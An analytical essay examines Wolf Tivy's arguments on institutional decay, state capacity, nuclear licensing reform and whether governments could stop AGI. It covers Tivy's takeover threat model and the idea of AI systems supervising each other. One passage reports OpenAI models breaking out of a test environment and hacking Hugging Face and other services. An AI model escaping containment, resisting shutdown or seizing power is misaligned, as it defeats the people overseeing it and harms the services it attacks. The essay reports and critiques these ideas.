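# Wolf Tivy on state capacity and whether institutions can steer powerful technology

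## Who is Wolf Tivy, and what does he mean by governance?

Wolf Tivy is a writer on politics and technology and a co-founder of *Palladium*, an American magazine about governance that began in 2018. He trained as an engineer, and he writes about institutions as if they were machines that people design, build, and sometimes forget how to maintain. He argues that Western institutions have decayed too far to set a direction for society or its technology, and that rebuilding them has to come before other large problems. He also argues that a machine with general intelligence is possible and would probably end human power unless a political regime stops anyone from building it.

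### From fuel cells to a magazine

Tivy is an American citizen who grew up in British Columbia and studied mechanical engineering in Canada. He told the podcaster Will Jarvis, in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* (2021), that he worked on fuel cells and other green technology until he got bored. He had also come to think that the biggest problems were not engineering problems, since engineers already knew how to solve those, and that something else was holding progress back. Jarvis suggested the example of nuclear power, which works but which governments fail to build. Tivy agreed, but said it had only been in the background of his thinking.

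Tivy says his worldview changed deeply sometime between 2011 and 2013, and his focus on governance came later. He and his friends discussed the obvious options, such as starting a company, starting a political movement or simply raising awareness. They decided that all of these ran into the same difficulty because nobody had a good theory of how to run a civilisation. They concluded that the theory had to come first. Someone would then have to persuade the people in power, or whoever replaced them, and build institutions to match. The other problems would be solved as a result.

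Tivy's argument depends heavily on that last step. He declined to tell Jarvis which problems had led him to governance, saying they didn't matter to the argument. But they may matter a good deal. Some problems persist because governments are incompetent, but others persist because the solution is expensive or because people want incompatible things, and a better theory of government would not obviously solve those.

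The friends were mostly from Vancouver, and Tivy thinks the place shaped the project. He describes it as a city with little for ambitious young people to be ambitious about, so they find each other. He says he also has fewer emotional commitments to American party politics because he grew up outside it. His environmentalism also comes from the area, with its old-growth forests and the clearcuts beside them.

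Jonah Bennett, who had spent four years in national security journalism, was part of the Vancouver circle. He and Tivy founded Palladium in September 2018, according to Flux's author page *Jonah Bennett*. Bennett wrote the founding essay and served as editor-in-chief, a job Tivy held by the time of the Jarvis interview. Today Palladium lists Tivy as Editor-at-Large and Founder, and its editor-in-chief is Samo Burja, a theorist of institutions whose ideas Tivy had already drawn on. The magazine belongs to a nonprofit, the American Governance Foundation. Palladium describes itself as non-partisan, publishes long articles free online, and sends members a quarterly print edition.

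### Governance futurism and the post-liberal

"Governance futurism" is the magazine's name for its programme. In *A New Golden Age of Governance*, Tivy (2021) describes its aim as replacing liberalism as the governing ideology of Western societies while keeping what liberalism achieved. The programme is futurist because it assumes that new forms of government can still be invented. Tivy names three areas of work that he thinks could usefully occupy the next two hundred years: designing better political institutions, restarting industrial development, and learning to manage the planet's climate and ecosystems. He puts institutions first because nobody can carry out the other two without them.

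Bennett's founding essay, Palladium's *Towards the Post-Liberal Synthesis* (2018), uses "liberalism" for a set of ideas that includes individual rights, free markets, free speech, democracy and limited government, together with the international order those ideas justify. The word does not mean the American left here, and most of the Western centre-right also fits the definition.

Bennett considers several explanations for liberalism's troubles. They might be temporary, or an accident such as a lost war might bring liberalism down without proving anything against it. He is more interested in an internal explanation, that liberalism may contain an error that prevents liberal societies from noticing or solving some problem, which then builds up. Palladium assumes that this is so and that an orderly replacement is possible. Bennett calls this replacement "post-liberal" and distinguishes it from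 the merely illiberal. A post-liberal philosophy would have to engage seriously with the liberal tradition and keep its good parts. It would also take in criticism from left and right, and start from how power actually works instead of from thought experiments about a state of nature. He expects it to have faults and to need replacing in turn.

Bennett does not explain in the essay what liberalism got wrong. He says openly that the magazine has suspicions about its true flaws and leaves them for more careful treatment elsewhere. A magazine may reasonably begin with a question, but Palladium adopted the case for a successor to liberalism before it had published an account of liberalism's flaws.

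Tivy's main complaint is that liberal societies no longer produce an elite that can agree on a goal and change course to reach it. He told Jarvis that people near the top try to improve their position within society when they should be asking what to use the society for. He blames a kind of individualism in which people treat careers and relationships as means to an end and never form the lasting loyalties that political action needs. He calls what is missing *asabiyyah*, a term from the fourteenth-century Tunisian scholar Ibn Khaldun that roughly means group feeling. He doubts that anyone can restore it by prescribing a new faith just because society needs one.

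Tivy leaves open whether liberalism caused the loss. When Jarvis asked about American decline since the early 1970s, Tivy offered several contributing factors, including globalisation, and said he had no single explanation.

### State capacity, and something wider

Part of what concerns Tivy is what political scientists call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, such as collecting the taxes it has levied, enforcing the laws it has passed, and finishing the railway it has announced. Researchers commonly measure it by things like tax revenue as a share of the economy or the quality of the civil service. These measures describe a government's means of acting, but they are little help in finding out who chose its goals, or whether anyone did.

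Tivy seldom uses the phrase "state capacity". When Jarvis asked him whether people overrate Chinese state capacity, he answered that they slightly overrate how much China has but underrate how seriously it should challenge Western assumptions. Tivy (2024) also mentions state capacity in passing in *Power Exists*, in a list of things that good policy might aim at. He more often writes about functional institutions or "real governance", which in the 2021 essay includes the renewal of elite culture as well as the mechanisms of state.

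Suppose a government decides to build ten nuclear reactors and after twenty years has finished one. A political scientist would call that weak state capacity, and Tivy would agree that the government had failed. Now suppose the government never decides to build anything, because the people whose agreement it needs distrust each other or think energy is somebody else's responsibility. Its agencies might be excellent, so by the ordinary definition its capacity could be intact. Tivy would say this government has also failed, and at a more basic level, because leaders who can't act together can't get their institutions to carry out even good ideas.

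The wider usage has some merit, since a competent bureaucracy is not much use without instructions. But it is harder to test. A country's tax receipts are easy to look up, but there is no agreed measure of elite cohesion, and people can easily infer a lack of cohesion from the same failures it is supposed to explain.

Tivy defines his other political terms just as broadly. He uses *ruling elite* to mean the people with strong influence over a society's central institutions, whether or not they hold office. A party donor or a newspaper editor could belong to it, and a minor cabinet minister might not. He told Jarvis that almost everything in society happens by the design of this class, or at least by its "implicit intention". This very strong claim is difficult to refute because the intention need only be implicit.

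Tivy uses *political order* to mean that a society's institutions work together under a central power that nobody seriously challenges. In *Power Exists*, he says that building this order is inseparable from what a state can do. A ministry needs the cooperation of courts, firms, local governments and its own staff to achieve a result. He sees the formal state as only the official part of a larger central power, and the line between state and society as imaginary. He therefore has little use for a concept that measures only government agencies.

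A *social technology* is a designed way of organising people, such as a bureaucracy or a school, that people can invent, build and lose. Tivy draws here on Burja's "great founder theory", which credits such inventions to talented individuals and small groups acting on purpose. Their loss matters as much to him as their invention. Following Burja again, he told Jarvis that industrial society had relied on older institutions to produce capable people, and had destroyed those institutions as it grew. He does not think any of this justifies central planning. He gives Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, as its best case and the Soviet Union as its worst.

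If the large institutions cannot reform themselves, Tivy's answer is the *seed institution*, a small independent body that develops a better way of governing and could grow as older institutions fail. Its initial size matters little to him, but it must be working on a better model and must survive while the society around it falters. He counts Palladium among the experiments already under way.

The remaining terms come from his writing on AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Tivy (2023) defines *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as a machine that can form its own view of the world, plan, act without people and defend itself against opponents. Many definitions cover only the range of tasks a machine can perform, but Tivy's includes conflict, and he regards anything less general as just software. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably want or do what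 people intend. A *singleton*, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government or a computer. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, a talk at a conference on religion and technology, Tivy (2024) uses the word more narrowly to mean an AI system that takes over the world and prevents anyone from developing unsafe AI.

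### The texts

Tivy has set out these ideas in scattered essays and conversations. Palladium's *Wolf Tivy* page lists fifteen pieces from July 2019 to April 2024, on subjects that range from jury service in a terrorism trial to the restoration of ecosystems. The ones that bear most directly on governance and technology, together with the Jarvis interview and the 2024 talk, run as follows:

- **July 2019.** An interview with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about the risk that AI poses to human dominance and the possible need to regulate concentrated computing power.
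- **December 2020.** *American Reform Is the Only Answer to China*, written with Stephen Pimentel, which locates the biggest threat to America's world order in the country's own dysfunction.
- **March 2021.** *A New Golden Age of Governance*, a statement of Palladium's programme and of why institutions come first.
- **May 2021.** The Jarvis interview, in which Tivy explains how he arrived at that programme.
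- **April 2023.** *Entrepreneurial Statecraft Gets the Goods*, which recommends direct material action over cultural movements as a way to reshape society.
- **August 2023.** *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, his case that AGI would displace humanity.
- **November 2023.** *Make Yourself Human Again*, an essay answering Nick Land, a British philosopher who expects machine intelligence to supersede the human kind.
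- **December 2023.** *God Hates Singletons*, which argues that nobody can align AI, because agency is inherently unstable.
- **April 2024.** *Power Exists*, on how a ruling elite should use its power. Palladium republished it from a philosophical journal, *The Side View*, so the essay may be older than its place here suggests.
- **April 2024.** The talk that shares its title with the November essay, in which he reviews four common attitudes to AI and rejects all of them.

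Tivy writes that he first got deep into AI in 2011, before the current wave of AI research and well before Palladium existed. In January 2020, he discussed AI strategy and digital totalitarianism with the writer Pasha Kamyshev on Palladium's podcast. He and Palladium did more on AI in 2023. That November Palladium co-hosted a month-long "AI Conclave" in Spain, and Tivy edited a print issue on AI, *Silicon Nemesis*, which included his August essay.

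He also socializes with people whose conclusions he rejects. VICE has described a private party that Tivy hosted to welcome Land to San Francisco, with guests from the technology right and from neoreaction, an anti-democratic school of thought. In the 2024 talk he called Land's arguments sophisticated and hard to refute, but told his audience not to surrender their own agency to them.

We found no essay, interview or talk by Tivy from 2025 or 2026, though he may have said more on X. His long-form arguments about AI therefore date from the year and a half after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

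## Why does he think existing institutions cannot direct technology?

When Tivy set out Palladium's programme in March 2021, he began with familiar failures. Trust in institutions had fallen, the parties hated each other more than they used to, and governments had first ignored the coronavirus and then bungled the response. He saw these failures as part of one long erosion of governing institutions, which he blamed on the condition of the elite.

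### From ideas to people to institutions

Tivy's argument starts from the premise that an idea has no effect unless somebody with power adopts it and has a working institution to carry it out. A minister who wants cheaper electricity, for example, won't get it if her department can't run a construction programme.

Tivy claims that the present elite has lost its *asabiyyah*, or group feeling. Ibn Khaldun thought every ruling group eventually lost this feeling and was replaced by rougher outsiders who still had it. Tivy calls the institutions such an elite leaves behind "zombified". They keep up their routines but no longer respond to new ideas.

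He concludes that decline will continue, and that nobody can deal with any other problem, until a new movement is strong enough to fill the gap in leadership. On this view, the present institutions could not make use of even a very good energy policy.

Tivy's conclusion is much stronger than his premises support. An elite with poor cohesion might govern most subjects badly and still manage a few well. If existing institutions have changed direction on something difficult without a new movement, Tivy has at least overstated his case.

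### Innovation as a coping mechanism

Tivy calls the hope that technology will find a way around bad government a coping mechanism for a society that has lost the ability to pursue real industrial progress. In his view, Americans tell themselves that China can't innovate, which he thinks is false, and that some wonderful invention will rescue them. Meanwhile they leave most of the possibilities of twentieth-century technology unused. He guessed to Jarvis that the Industrial Revolution was perhaps a tenth complete. He also thinks that without an industrial base, inventions come to nothing or a more industrious rival exploits them.

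Tivy's clearest example is nuclear power. He told Jarvis that people hope fusion will save them but don't use the fission reactors they already know how to build, so he doubted that a new kind of reactor would make any difference. He granted that nuclear power has problems, but he doubted that safety was the real barrier, because governments allow gain-of-function research, which he considers far deadlier. That research makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He didn't say what the real barrier was, and told Jarvis he did not want to get into the subject.

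The example shows that invention is not enough. It doesn't show that elites are to blame, because a reactor can work perfectly and still be a bad purchase. The last two large reactors Americans completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started up about seven years late. Tivy would presumably reply that bad governance made them expensive, which may be right, but he would have to explain how.

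France is better evidence for his view than anything he cites. In 1974 a close-knit group of officials and state engineers committed the country to nuclear power, and the national utility built more than fifty reactors in about twenty-five years. The same utility later took seventeen years to build a single reactor at Flamanville. France seems to have had the kind of elite Tivy admires and then lost the ability to build this way, although it was at its best in the years when he thinks the West was breaking down.

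His other example is the environment, which he calls a control problem. Engineers use the phrase for keeping a system in a chosen state by measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Tivy thinks that cutting pollution will no longer be enough and that people will have to actively steer the climate and ecosystems, through methods such as geoengineering, restoring soils and greening deserts. Here he accepts that new techniques are necessary, but somebody must also choose the state to aim for, and he sees nobody with the power or skill to do so.

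Tivy says that elites come closer to agreement on the environment than on industry or institutional reform, but decades of international accords have missed their goals. If elites agree and still fail, a lack of agreement can't be the whole problem. Tivy replies that the consensus is partly a pretence. I don't think that is enough, because countries also disagree over who should pay, and stronger group feeling in Washington would not settle India's use of coal. Tivy later moved some way towards this view. In *The Rise of the Garden Empires* (2022), he expects rival powers to look after their own environments. He thinks planetary geoengineering is possible but would be late and painful, and he expects no lasting world government to run it.

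### What broke, and when

Tivy dates the break to 1973. He told Jarvis that it is visible in any graph, though he could never work out what event started it. In Palladium's *American Reform Is the Only Answer to China* (2020), he and Stephen Pimentel put the start of the stagnation in the early 1970s at the latest. They regard the Apollo missions, which ended in 1972, as the last time America's leaders showed they could use engineering for large social ends. They argue that if China vanished tomorrow or became a compliant democracy, America would have fewer spies to worry about, but its economy and institutions would still be hollow.

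In the Jarvis interview, Tivy offers several causes:

- **Retirement.** The people who had trained before the Second World War left their posts in the early 1970s, and many of the young were disillusioned with the society they had inherited.
- **A failed succession.** The New Deal had replaced a tired elite with a new one. Depression and war gave the newcomers a common purpose for a while, but they never built a lasting order of their own.
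- **Globalisation.** Employers gained access to labour abroad, so American workers lost bargaining power and the settlement between the classes broke down.

He added that he didn't understand the economics of the period very well and doubted there was a single explanation. The admission is sensible, but it weakens the case for his remedy. If workers lost out because capital could move abroad, a more cohesive elite might have moved the factories sooner.

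Tivy also briefly mentioned that North America cleaned up a lot of pollution after the break. But Congress and the new Environmental Protection Agency forced whole industries to change how they operated during the same years when he thinks institutions lost the power to steer. One could argue that the United States had changed its goals and become better at stopping things and worse at building them.

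The most ambitious explanation is Burja's thesis that industry used up the older institutions it relied on. He gives the history in Palladium's *The End of Industrial Society* (2021). Protestant communities had taught strangers to trust each other, so a merchant could send a partner across the world for years on a handshake. Some aristocratic circles, such as Britain's Royal Society, gave high status to people who reported their experiments truthfully. These habits made long-distance trade and practical science possible, which together made the factory city possible.

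The factory city then broke up the communities that had produced the habits. Mass schooling, professional credentials and science by committee replaced them, and Burja considers these inferior copies. Each generation learned to operate the system it inherited without learning the principles behind it. He gives the example of marketing. Its inventors had studied human psychology in depth, while their successors had only grown up surrounded by advertisements. When factory work declined, governments and firms created white-collar jobs to absorb people, and bureaucracies can decay for a long time before anybody notices.

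Burja's account of how a society could lose an ability without deciding to is plausible but difficult to test. In his scenario, real wealth shrinks by 1% a year for a century while official figures show growth of 2%. He can point to the Soviet Union, whose official output rose through decades of stagnation. But if we can't trust the statistics when they look good, it's hard to see what evidence would show that the decline isn't happening.

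### Seeds, and then statecraft

In the 2021 essay, Tivy expects his seed institutions to experiment for years, find each other, exchange ideas and start to think of themselves as a movement. The existing powers then notice and try to absorb them. If the movement has real solutions and keeps its working core intact, it can become the basis of a new order. Otherwise, the powerful push it aside. Tivy thinks the work could take a century or more, which is a long time to wait if AI keeps advancing quickly.

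Two years later, he no longer favored movements. In Palladium's *Entrepreneurial Statecraft Gets the Goods* (2023), he warns that people who like the atmosphere and contribute little end up running them. He recommends governing something instead, however small. A few friends might take over a neglected local building or institution and run it properly, then use the trust and reputation they gain to take on something larger, and eventually a city.

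Tivy's model is the history of rockets. German amateurs in the 1920s dreamed of space stations, but they worked on engines and flight controls, the parts on which everything else depended. The army and later NASA scaled up the work. Tivy thinks the political equivalent of the engine is a group's ability to hold power together without relying on contracts or courts. He says technology founders lack this ability because they are used to cooperating through company shares, and nobody can own shares in a political cause. A crisis helps only those who have capable people ready, as Franklin Roosevelt did when the Depression created an opening for him.

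This is more practical than the 2021 programme, and a reader could start on it next week. But the comparison with rockets makes it look more promising than it is, because builders learn from a rocket that explodes, while a badly run institution can last for decades with its founders believing it a success. Tivy also cites Robert Moses, who built an empire in New York out of a parks bureau, as an example of how far a modest start can lead. Moses drove expressways through neighbourhoods whose residents had almost no means of stopping him, and Americans adopted many of the procedures that now delay construction partly in reaction to planners like him.

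### How weak is the American state?

General measures of state capacity don't show a collapse. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which combines surveys and expert ratings, has long placed the United States in roughly the top fifth of countries. Tivy could fairly object that the index records what people think of the civil service and policymaking, so a country can score well while building very little.

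Construction costs support him better. *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), by the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, found that real spending per new mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Labour and material prices explained little of the rise. Higher incomes and house prices statistically accounted for about half of it, and the paper found suggestive evidence that "citizen voice", the growing power of residents to influence or contest a project, also contributed. So something did change at about the time Tivy says it did, but in this case it looks less like decay than like a richer public asking for more expensive roads and gaining the legal means to insist on them.

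Operation Warp Speed is the best counterexample. The federal government launched it in May 2020 to get a coronavirus vaccine, and regulators authorised the first one that December. Officials bought doses before the trials had finished, so companies could start manufacturing without bearing the whole risk of failure, and ran steps in parallel that are normally done one after another. In his 2021 essay, published three months after the first authorisation, Tivy condemns the handling of the pandemic at every level of society without mentioning the vaccines. He would have been right to criticise the rollout, since only about three million Americans had received a first dose by the end of December, against an official goal of twenty million. Still, the American state had organised a very fast technological programme amid the polarisation that he thought made such things impossible.

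An emergency may create a temporary *asabiyyah*, and Tivy believes crises open up possibilities. This explanation would preserve the theory, but it would also mean that the existing elite can act together when it sees a strong enough reason.

### Nuclear reform as a test

Nuclear licensing is a fairer test, because there was no emergency on that scale and Tivy chose the example himself. He predicted in 2021 that attempts to restart industry with a few policy initiatives within the present system would fail. Congress passed one such initiative, the ADVANCE Act, in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, to work faster, and told the Department of Energy to get at least three experimental reactors running by 4 July 2026.

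Four US microreactors met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Each reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The last, built by Aalo Atomics, did so less than eight months after groundbreaking. Aalo's president said that physics had never been the hardest problem and that "our country simply forgot how to build", which sounds like Burja's view. But Aalo was less than three years old, so if the country had forgotten, its speed suggests that a new company can relearn quickly.

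Aalo's reactor ran only at zero power, meaning it sustained a reaction without producing useful energy. The company plans to generate electricity from a second reactor in 2027. The developers also worked under the Energy Department's authority, so they didn't need to go through the NRC's commercial licensing process. They showed that Americans can still build small experimental reactors fast when the government offers an alternative to that process.

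The ordinary licensing route is also changing. Hearings on contested licence applications often took years, partly because they waited for the NRC's staff to finish a technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which hearings will begin during the review, and the commission aims to finish most of them in about a year. The safety standards for a licence stay the same. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the commission has also agreed to consider test data from the government's demonstration reactors, in a rule that took less than seven months from proposal to final version.

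Other parts of the reform are less simple. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a single proposed rule of 553 pages. In a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray count 27 rulemakings and ask whether anybody has assessed their combined effect on safety. They are especially worried about a proposal to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The commission is also limiting its independent safety committee to novel and safety-significant questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman approves of this change. If the commission issues licences faster by checking less, it has not necessarily become more capable.

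The NRC also has fewer people to do the work. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the agency lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given it new powers to hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had given bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials blamed a reorganisation and an unfinished planning tool, which they had postponed finishing several times.

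### Elites or rules?

Other writers on state capacity put more of the blame on law and administration. The law professor Nicholas Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), argues that the procedures American lawyers add to make government legitimate and accountable often stop agencies from acting and help those who prefer the status quo. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes in *Recoding America* (2023) how civil servants struggle to deliver programmes under accumulated rules that nobody is responsible for removing.

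Tivy also complains of red tape in the 2023 Palladium essay, and he wants a regime that is "unencumbered" as well as competent. But he treats the rules as a symptom. He thinks a confident elite would have cleared them away, so their survival is evidence that there isn't one. Bagley's argument gives him some support, because the faith in procedure that Bagley attacks is held by an elite profession.

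The two diagnoses lead to very different remedies, however. If the trouble is mainly procedural, legislators can amend the statutes and agencies can rewrite their rules, over perhaps a decade. If it lies in the character of the elite, those repairs won't last and the country needs new people with different loyalties. So far the nuclear reforms are evidence for the procedural remedy. Republicans and Democrats who agreed on little else supported them, and two administrations hostile to each other pushed in the same direction, without needing a shared philosophy of government.

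The staffing figures complicate both sides of the argument. Congress changed the law but the NRC barely used its new powers, which looks much like the kind of institution Tivy describes, one that new ideas can't move. But a determined leadership can also weaken an agency. Programmable Mutter's *What will happen to U.S. economic power under Trump?* argues that the administration wants to dismember what other people call state capacity, because it believes the permanent bureaucracy gets in its way. The NRC retirements don't prove that, but Tivy's account makes little allowance for the possibility that a united leadership doesn't want capable institutions beneath it.

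Large reactors will be a better test than small ones. *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the administration plans to lend $17.5 billion towards ten of them, much less than the two at Vogtle cost. If builders working under the new rules still run years late and far over budget, that will be evidence against blaming procedure and for Burja's claim that the country has lost the skill to build them.

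## Who could govern advanced AI, on his account?

On Tivy's account, governing advanced AI would require institutions to stop a rich industry from building what it most wants to build, whereas reviving nuclear power requires the same institutions to get something built. If they don't stop the industry, he thinks nobody will govern advanced AI for long, because power will pass to the machines. He makes this case in his August 2023 essay, much of which discusses whether AGI is possible before it turns to politics at the end.

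### Owners without power

Tivy starts with industry, where an AGI could direct robots in mines and factories. The factories could make parts for more robots, until the whole system ran without human workers or managers. He expects people to help enthusiastically because there would be a lot of money in it. In the end people would still own things, carry legal responsibility and collect taxes and benefits, but they would produce nothing.

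Tivy sees two ways people might keep this comfortable position. The machines might have goals that support it, which is the aim of alignment, or people might stay strong enough to enforce it.

He doubts alignment mainly because engineers normally make a machine safe by letting it fail, switching it off and fixing the fault, and they can't do this with a machine that can stop them. He adds that a more intelligent system finds more unforeseen ways to satisfy its instructions, so the problem gets harder as the systems improve. An automated industry also doesn't need clean air or water, and could ruin the environment for people without harming itself.

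Tivy answers the hope of enforcement with the maxim "Power follows substance", meaning that a position is secure only if it rests on a strong material advantage in the abilities that decide conflicts. A legal title to the robots would therefore be worth only as much as the owner's ability to enforce it. He thinks classes that lose this advantage get phased out, and that a serious war speeds up the process. He says the bureaucracies that organised mass mobilisation in the world wars became the new regimes afterwards, whichever side had nominally won, and he expects a war fought with AGI to produce AGI regimes.

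Tivy concludes that people would become an "expensive and doomed vestigial class". He thinks this depends only on the balance of abilities, not on surprise or how fast the change happens.

### From superior ability to replacement

The industrial step is the easiest to accept as possible, though nobody has built anything close to a closed loop of this kind. Making advanced chips alone takes thousands of specialised suppliers. People would have real bargaining power as long as the machines needed some of them, but Tivy says little about how they might use it.

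The maxim about power has obvious exceptions. American presidents have commanded the army for more than two centuries without being able to outfight it. A colonel considering a coup has to guess whether other officers will join him, and where civilian rule is well established he usually expects they won't. Tivy could answer that soldiers are citizens too, with families and pensions in the society they would be overthrowing, and that machines would have no such ties. Identical copies of one AI system might also predict each other much more easily than colonels can. This is a good answer, but it makes the conclusion depend on the machines' goals and how well they coordinate, when Tivy had said only the balance of abilities matters.

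He also conflates losing power with losing everything. Britain's hereditary peers lost most of their political power over the twentieth century, and many of their families are still rich. To argue that obsolescence leads to extinction, Tivy must also claim that machines would find people too wasteful to keep. He says competition would force them to eliminate waste. But an automated economy might be so productive that supporting eight billion people would take very little of its output, and a system far ahead of its rivals could spare the resources.

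Economists have another objection, from comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one still gains by concentrating on what it does best. So people might keep working alongside superior machines. However, the weaker party won't necessarily earn enough to live on. American farms and cities had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had made most of them not worth feeding. Comparative advantage also assumes that the stronger party trades instead of taking what it wants, which is the point in dispute.

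The biggest gap is in the treatment of alignment. Tivy writes that aligning a superintelligence "may just be impossible", but a few paragraphs later he says that advanced AGI makes human obsolescence unavoidable on any reasonable assumptions. The second statement doesn't follow from the first. If alignment is merely very hard, and somebody manages it, the machines would hold the decisive power and use some of it on people's behalf. People would no longer rule in that case, so Tivy would be right about power, but they would not have to die out. (He tried to close the gap that December in "God Hates Singletons", which argues that no agent's goals stay stable.)

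### Hiring some machines to watch the others

One popular proposal is to have some AI systems supervise others. Tivy compares this to relying on mercenaries for basic security, because the mercenaries eventually notice that they hold the power.

Machiavelli gave rulers much the same warning in *The Prince*. One of his examples was Francesco Sforza, who was hired to defend the republic of Milan and made himself its duke in 1450. But Venice hired mercenaries for centuries and never lost the city to one. It sent civilian officials into the field with its commanders and kept its fleet under its own command. In 1432 it executed Carmagnola, a famous general it suspected of disloyalty.

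AI companies are trying to do roughly what Venice did, by monitoring their systems and limiting what each can access. But a Venetian official could understand what a general was doing, whereas a person might need another machine to explain the work of a much more intelligent one. Tivy's comparison therefore applies best to systems far beyond human ability. Supervision may well be enough for weaker systems, which he accepts will be fairly straightforward to control.

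### The garden rake, three years later

The essay opens at a dinner party, where Tivy asked another guest what would happen if he got into a fight with his AI tool. The man looked at him as if he had proposed a war against a garden rake. Tivy thought this reaction was wrong about AGI but fair about the software of the day. He wrote that ChatGPT wasn't much closer than a rake to defending itself, and that no program could yet report what it had learned from experience over the past week or decide to keep quiet because answering would interfere with its plans.

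That was in August 2023, when people mostly used chatbots to answer one question at a time. By late 2026, AI agents work for long stretches on programming and research without a person directing each step. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that could solve hard, open-ended problems, but whose persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of these failures, so the company paused access and built new ones. In a separate incident that month, as Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

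Simple tools such as rakes don't do that, but these systems still fall short of Tivy's definition because they run in data centres that people own and power, and OpenAI could still halt its own work. The company was also doing the ordinary safety engineering that Tivy describes, learning from a failure and trying again. He expected this to work on machines less capable than their makers, so this case is not evidence for or against his prediction about machines that surpass them.

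### A regime that says no

Tivy writes that AGI remains a live possibility as long as the industry stays committed to building it and the political regime keeps allowing it. He expects the industry to carry on by default, so he sees the regime as the one thing people can control. He doesn't say what it should do, such as sign a treaty, pass a statute or limit computing power. In his 2024 talk, he offers only personal advice, to develop one's own moral agency instead of worshipping or fearing AI.

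This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 essay, in which Tivy argued that the present elite can't change direction on anything. If so, it can't stop AGI either. He doesn't discuss this conflict in either essay.

Tivy had already noticed the problem in 2019, when he told Jaan Tallinn in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* that if AGI turned out to be a mistake, society would need the "state capacity and strategic capacity" to do something about it. By strategic capacity he meant the ability to understand a situation and then act to change it. He said this would require more of human institutions than he was comfortable expecting, so better institutions were on "the critical path of the AI issue". This is the most direct link he makes between state capacity and AI. He also thought then that the state might have to take over AI development and steer it, as it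 had with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The 2023 essay drops that option and leaves only a choice between stopping AGI and being replaced by it.

Tallinn proposed regulating computing power. He argued that algorithms are very hard to police, but large collections of chips are hard to hide because satellites can observe the sites and the energy they use. Governments could prepare to control computing power roughly as they control nuclear materials. He wasn't sure regulation was a good idea and didn't want it yet, but he wanted governments to be able to impose it if things got out of hand. When Tivy brought up the state, Tallinn replied that it depended on how much one trusted governments.

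Tallinn's proposal fits badly with Tivy's later claim, made in 2023, that the right person working in a basement could publish a design for AGI tomorrow. If AGI needs only a clever idea, counting chips won't prevent it. Tallinn thought that more computing power also makes the ideas easier to find. The leading systems of 2026 have come from companies with enormous data centres, which so far supports his view.

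### Is stopping easier than steering?

Tivy's two positions would be compatible if stopping something took less capacity than steering it. Steering AI would require a government to know what it wanted, agree on it, and get thousands of people to carry it out well for years, while stopping a project might require only a legal order and a company that obeys. A state in the condition Tivy describes might therefore still be quite good at stopping projects. America's record on construction since the 1970s supports this idea.

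But a ban on AGI would have to last, and other countries would have to keep to it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Governments had agreed on the ban easily enough, but the convention provided no inspectors to check compliance. Data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing, which Tallinn admitted is hard to monitor. Somebody would also have to decide which research was too close to AGI, and revise that decision as methods improved. A permanent ban would therefore need much of the competence that steering needs.

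The other way to reconcile the positions is for people to rebuild their institutions first and then deal with AI. Tivy's remark about the critical path suggests this order. But he thinks the rebuilding could take a century or more, which may be too slow. Tallinn told him in 2019 that with only ten years until AGI, it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get governments up to speed, but that slow reform could be very valuable if AGI was fifty or seventy years away. Tallinn's own median guess was the 2040s, which is much too early for Tivy's programme. Tivy thinks such forecasts have little basis, but that isn't a reason to expect AGI to be a century away.

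A temporary halt might allow time to rebuild institutions, but a halt lasting many decades would depend on those institutions already being rebuilt.

### The June order

The American government tested part of this in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new advanced AI models and disclaimed any power to license them. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

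According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and barred foreign nationals from using two models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order is evidence against the view that the American state can't act on AI. A few officials got a product with hundreds of millions of users withdrawn, without a new movement or a new elite. The order is also a problem for the maxim "Power follows substance", since Anthropic had the advanced machines but still obeyed. One could reply that the substance that counts is courts and police, which the state still controls. That is sensible, but it makes the maxim less useful for prediction, because people may learn which ability was decisive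 only after the conflict is over.

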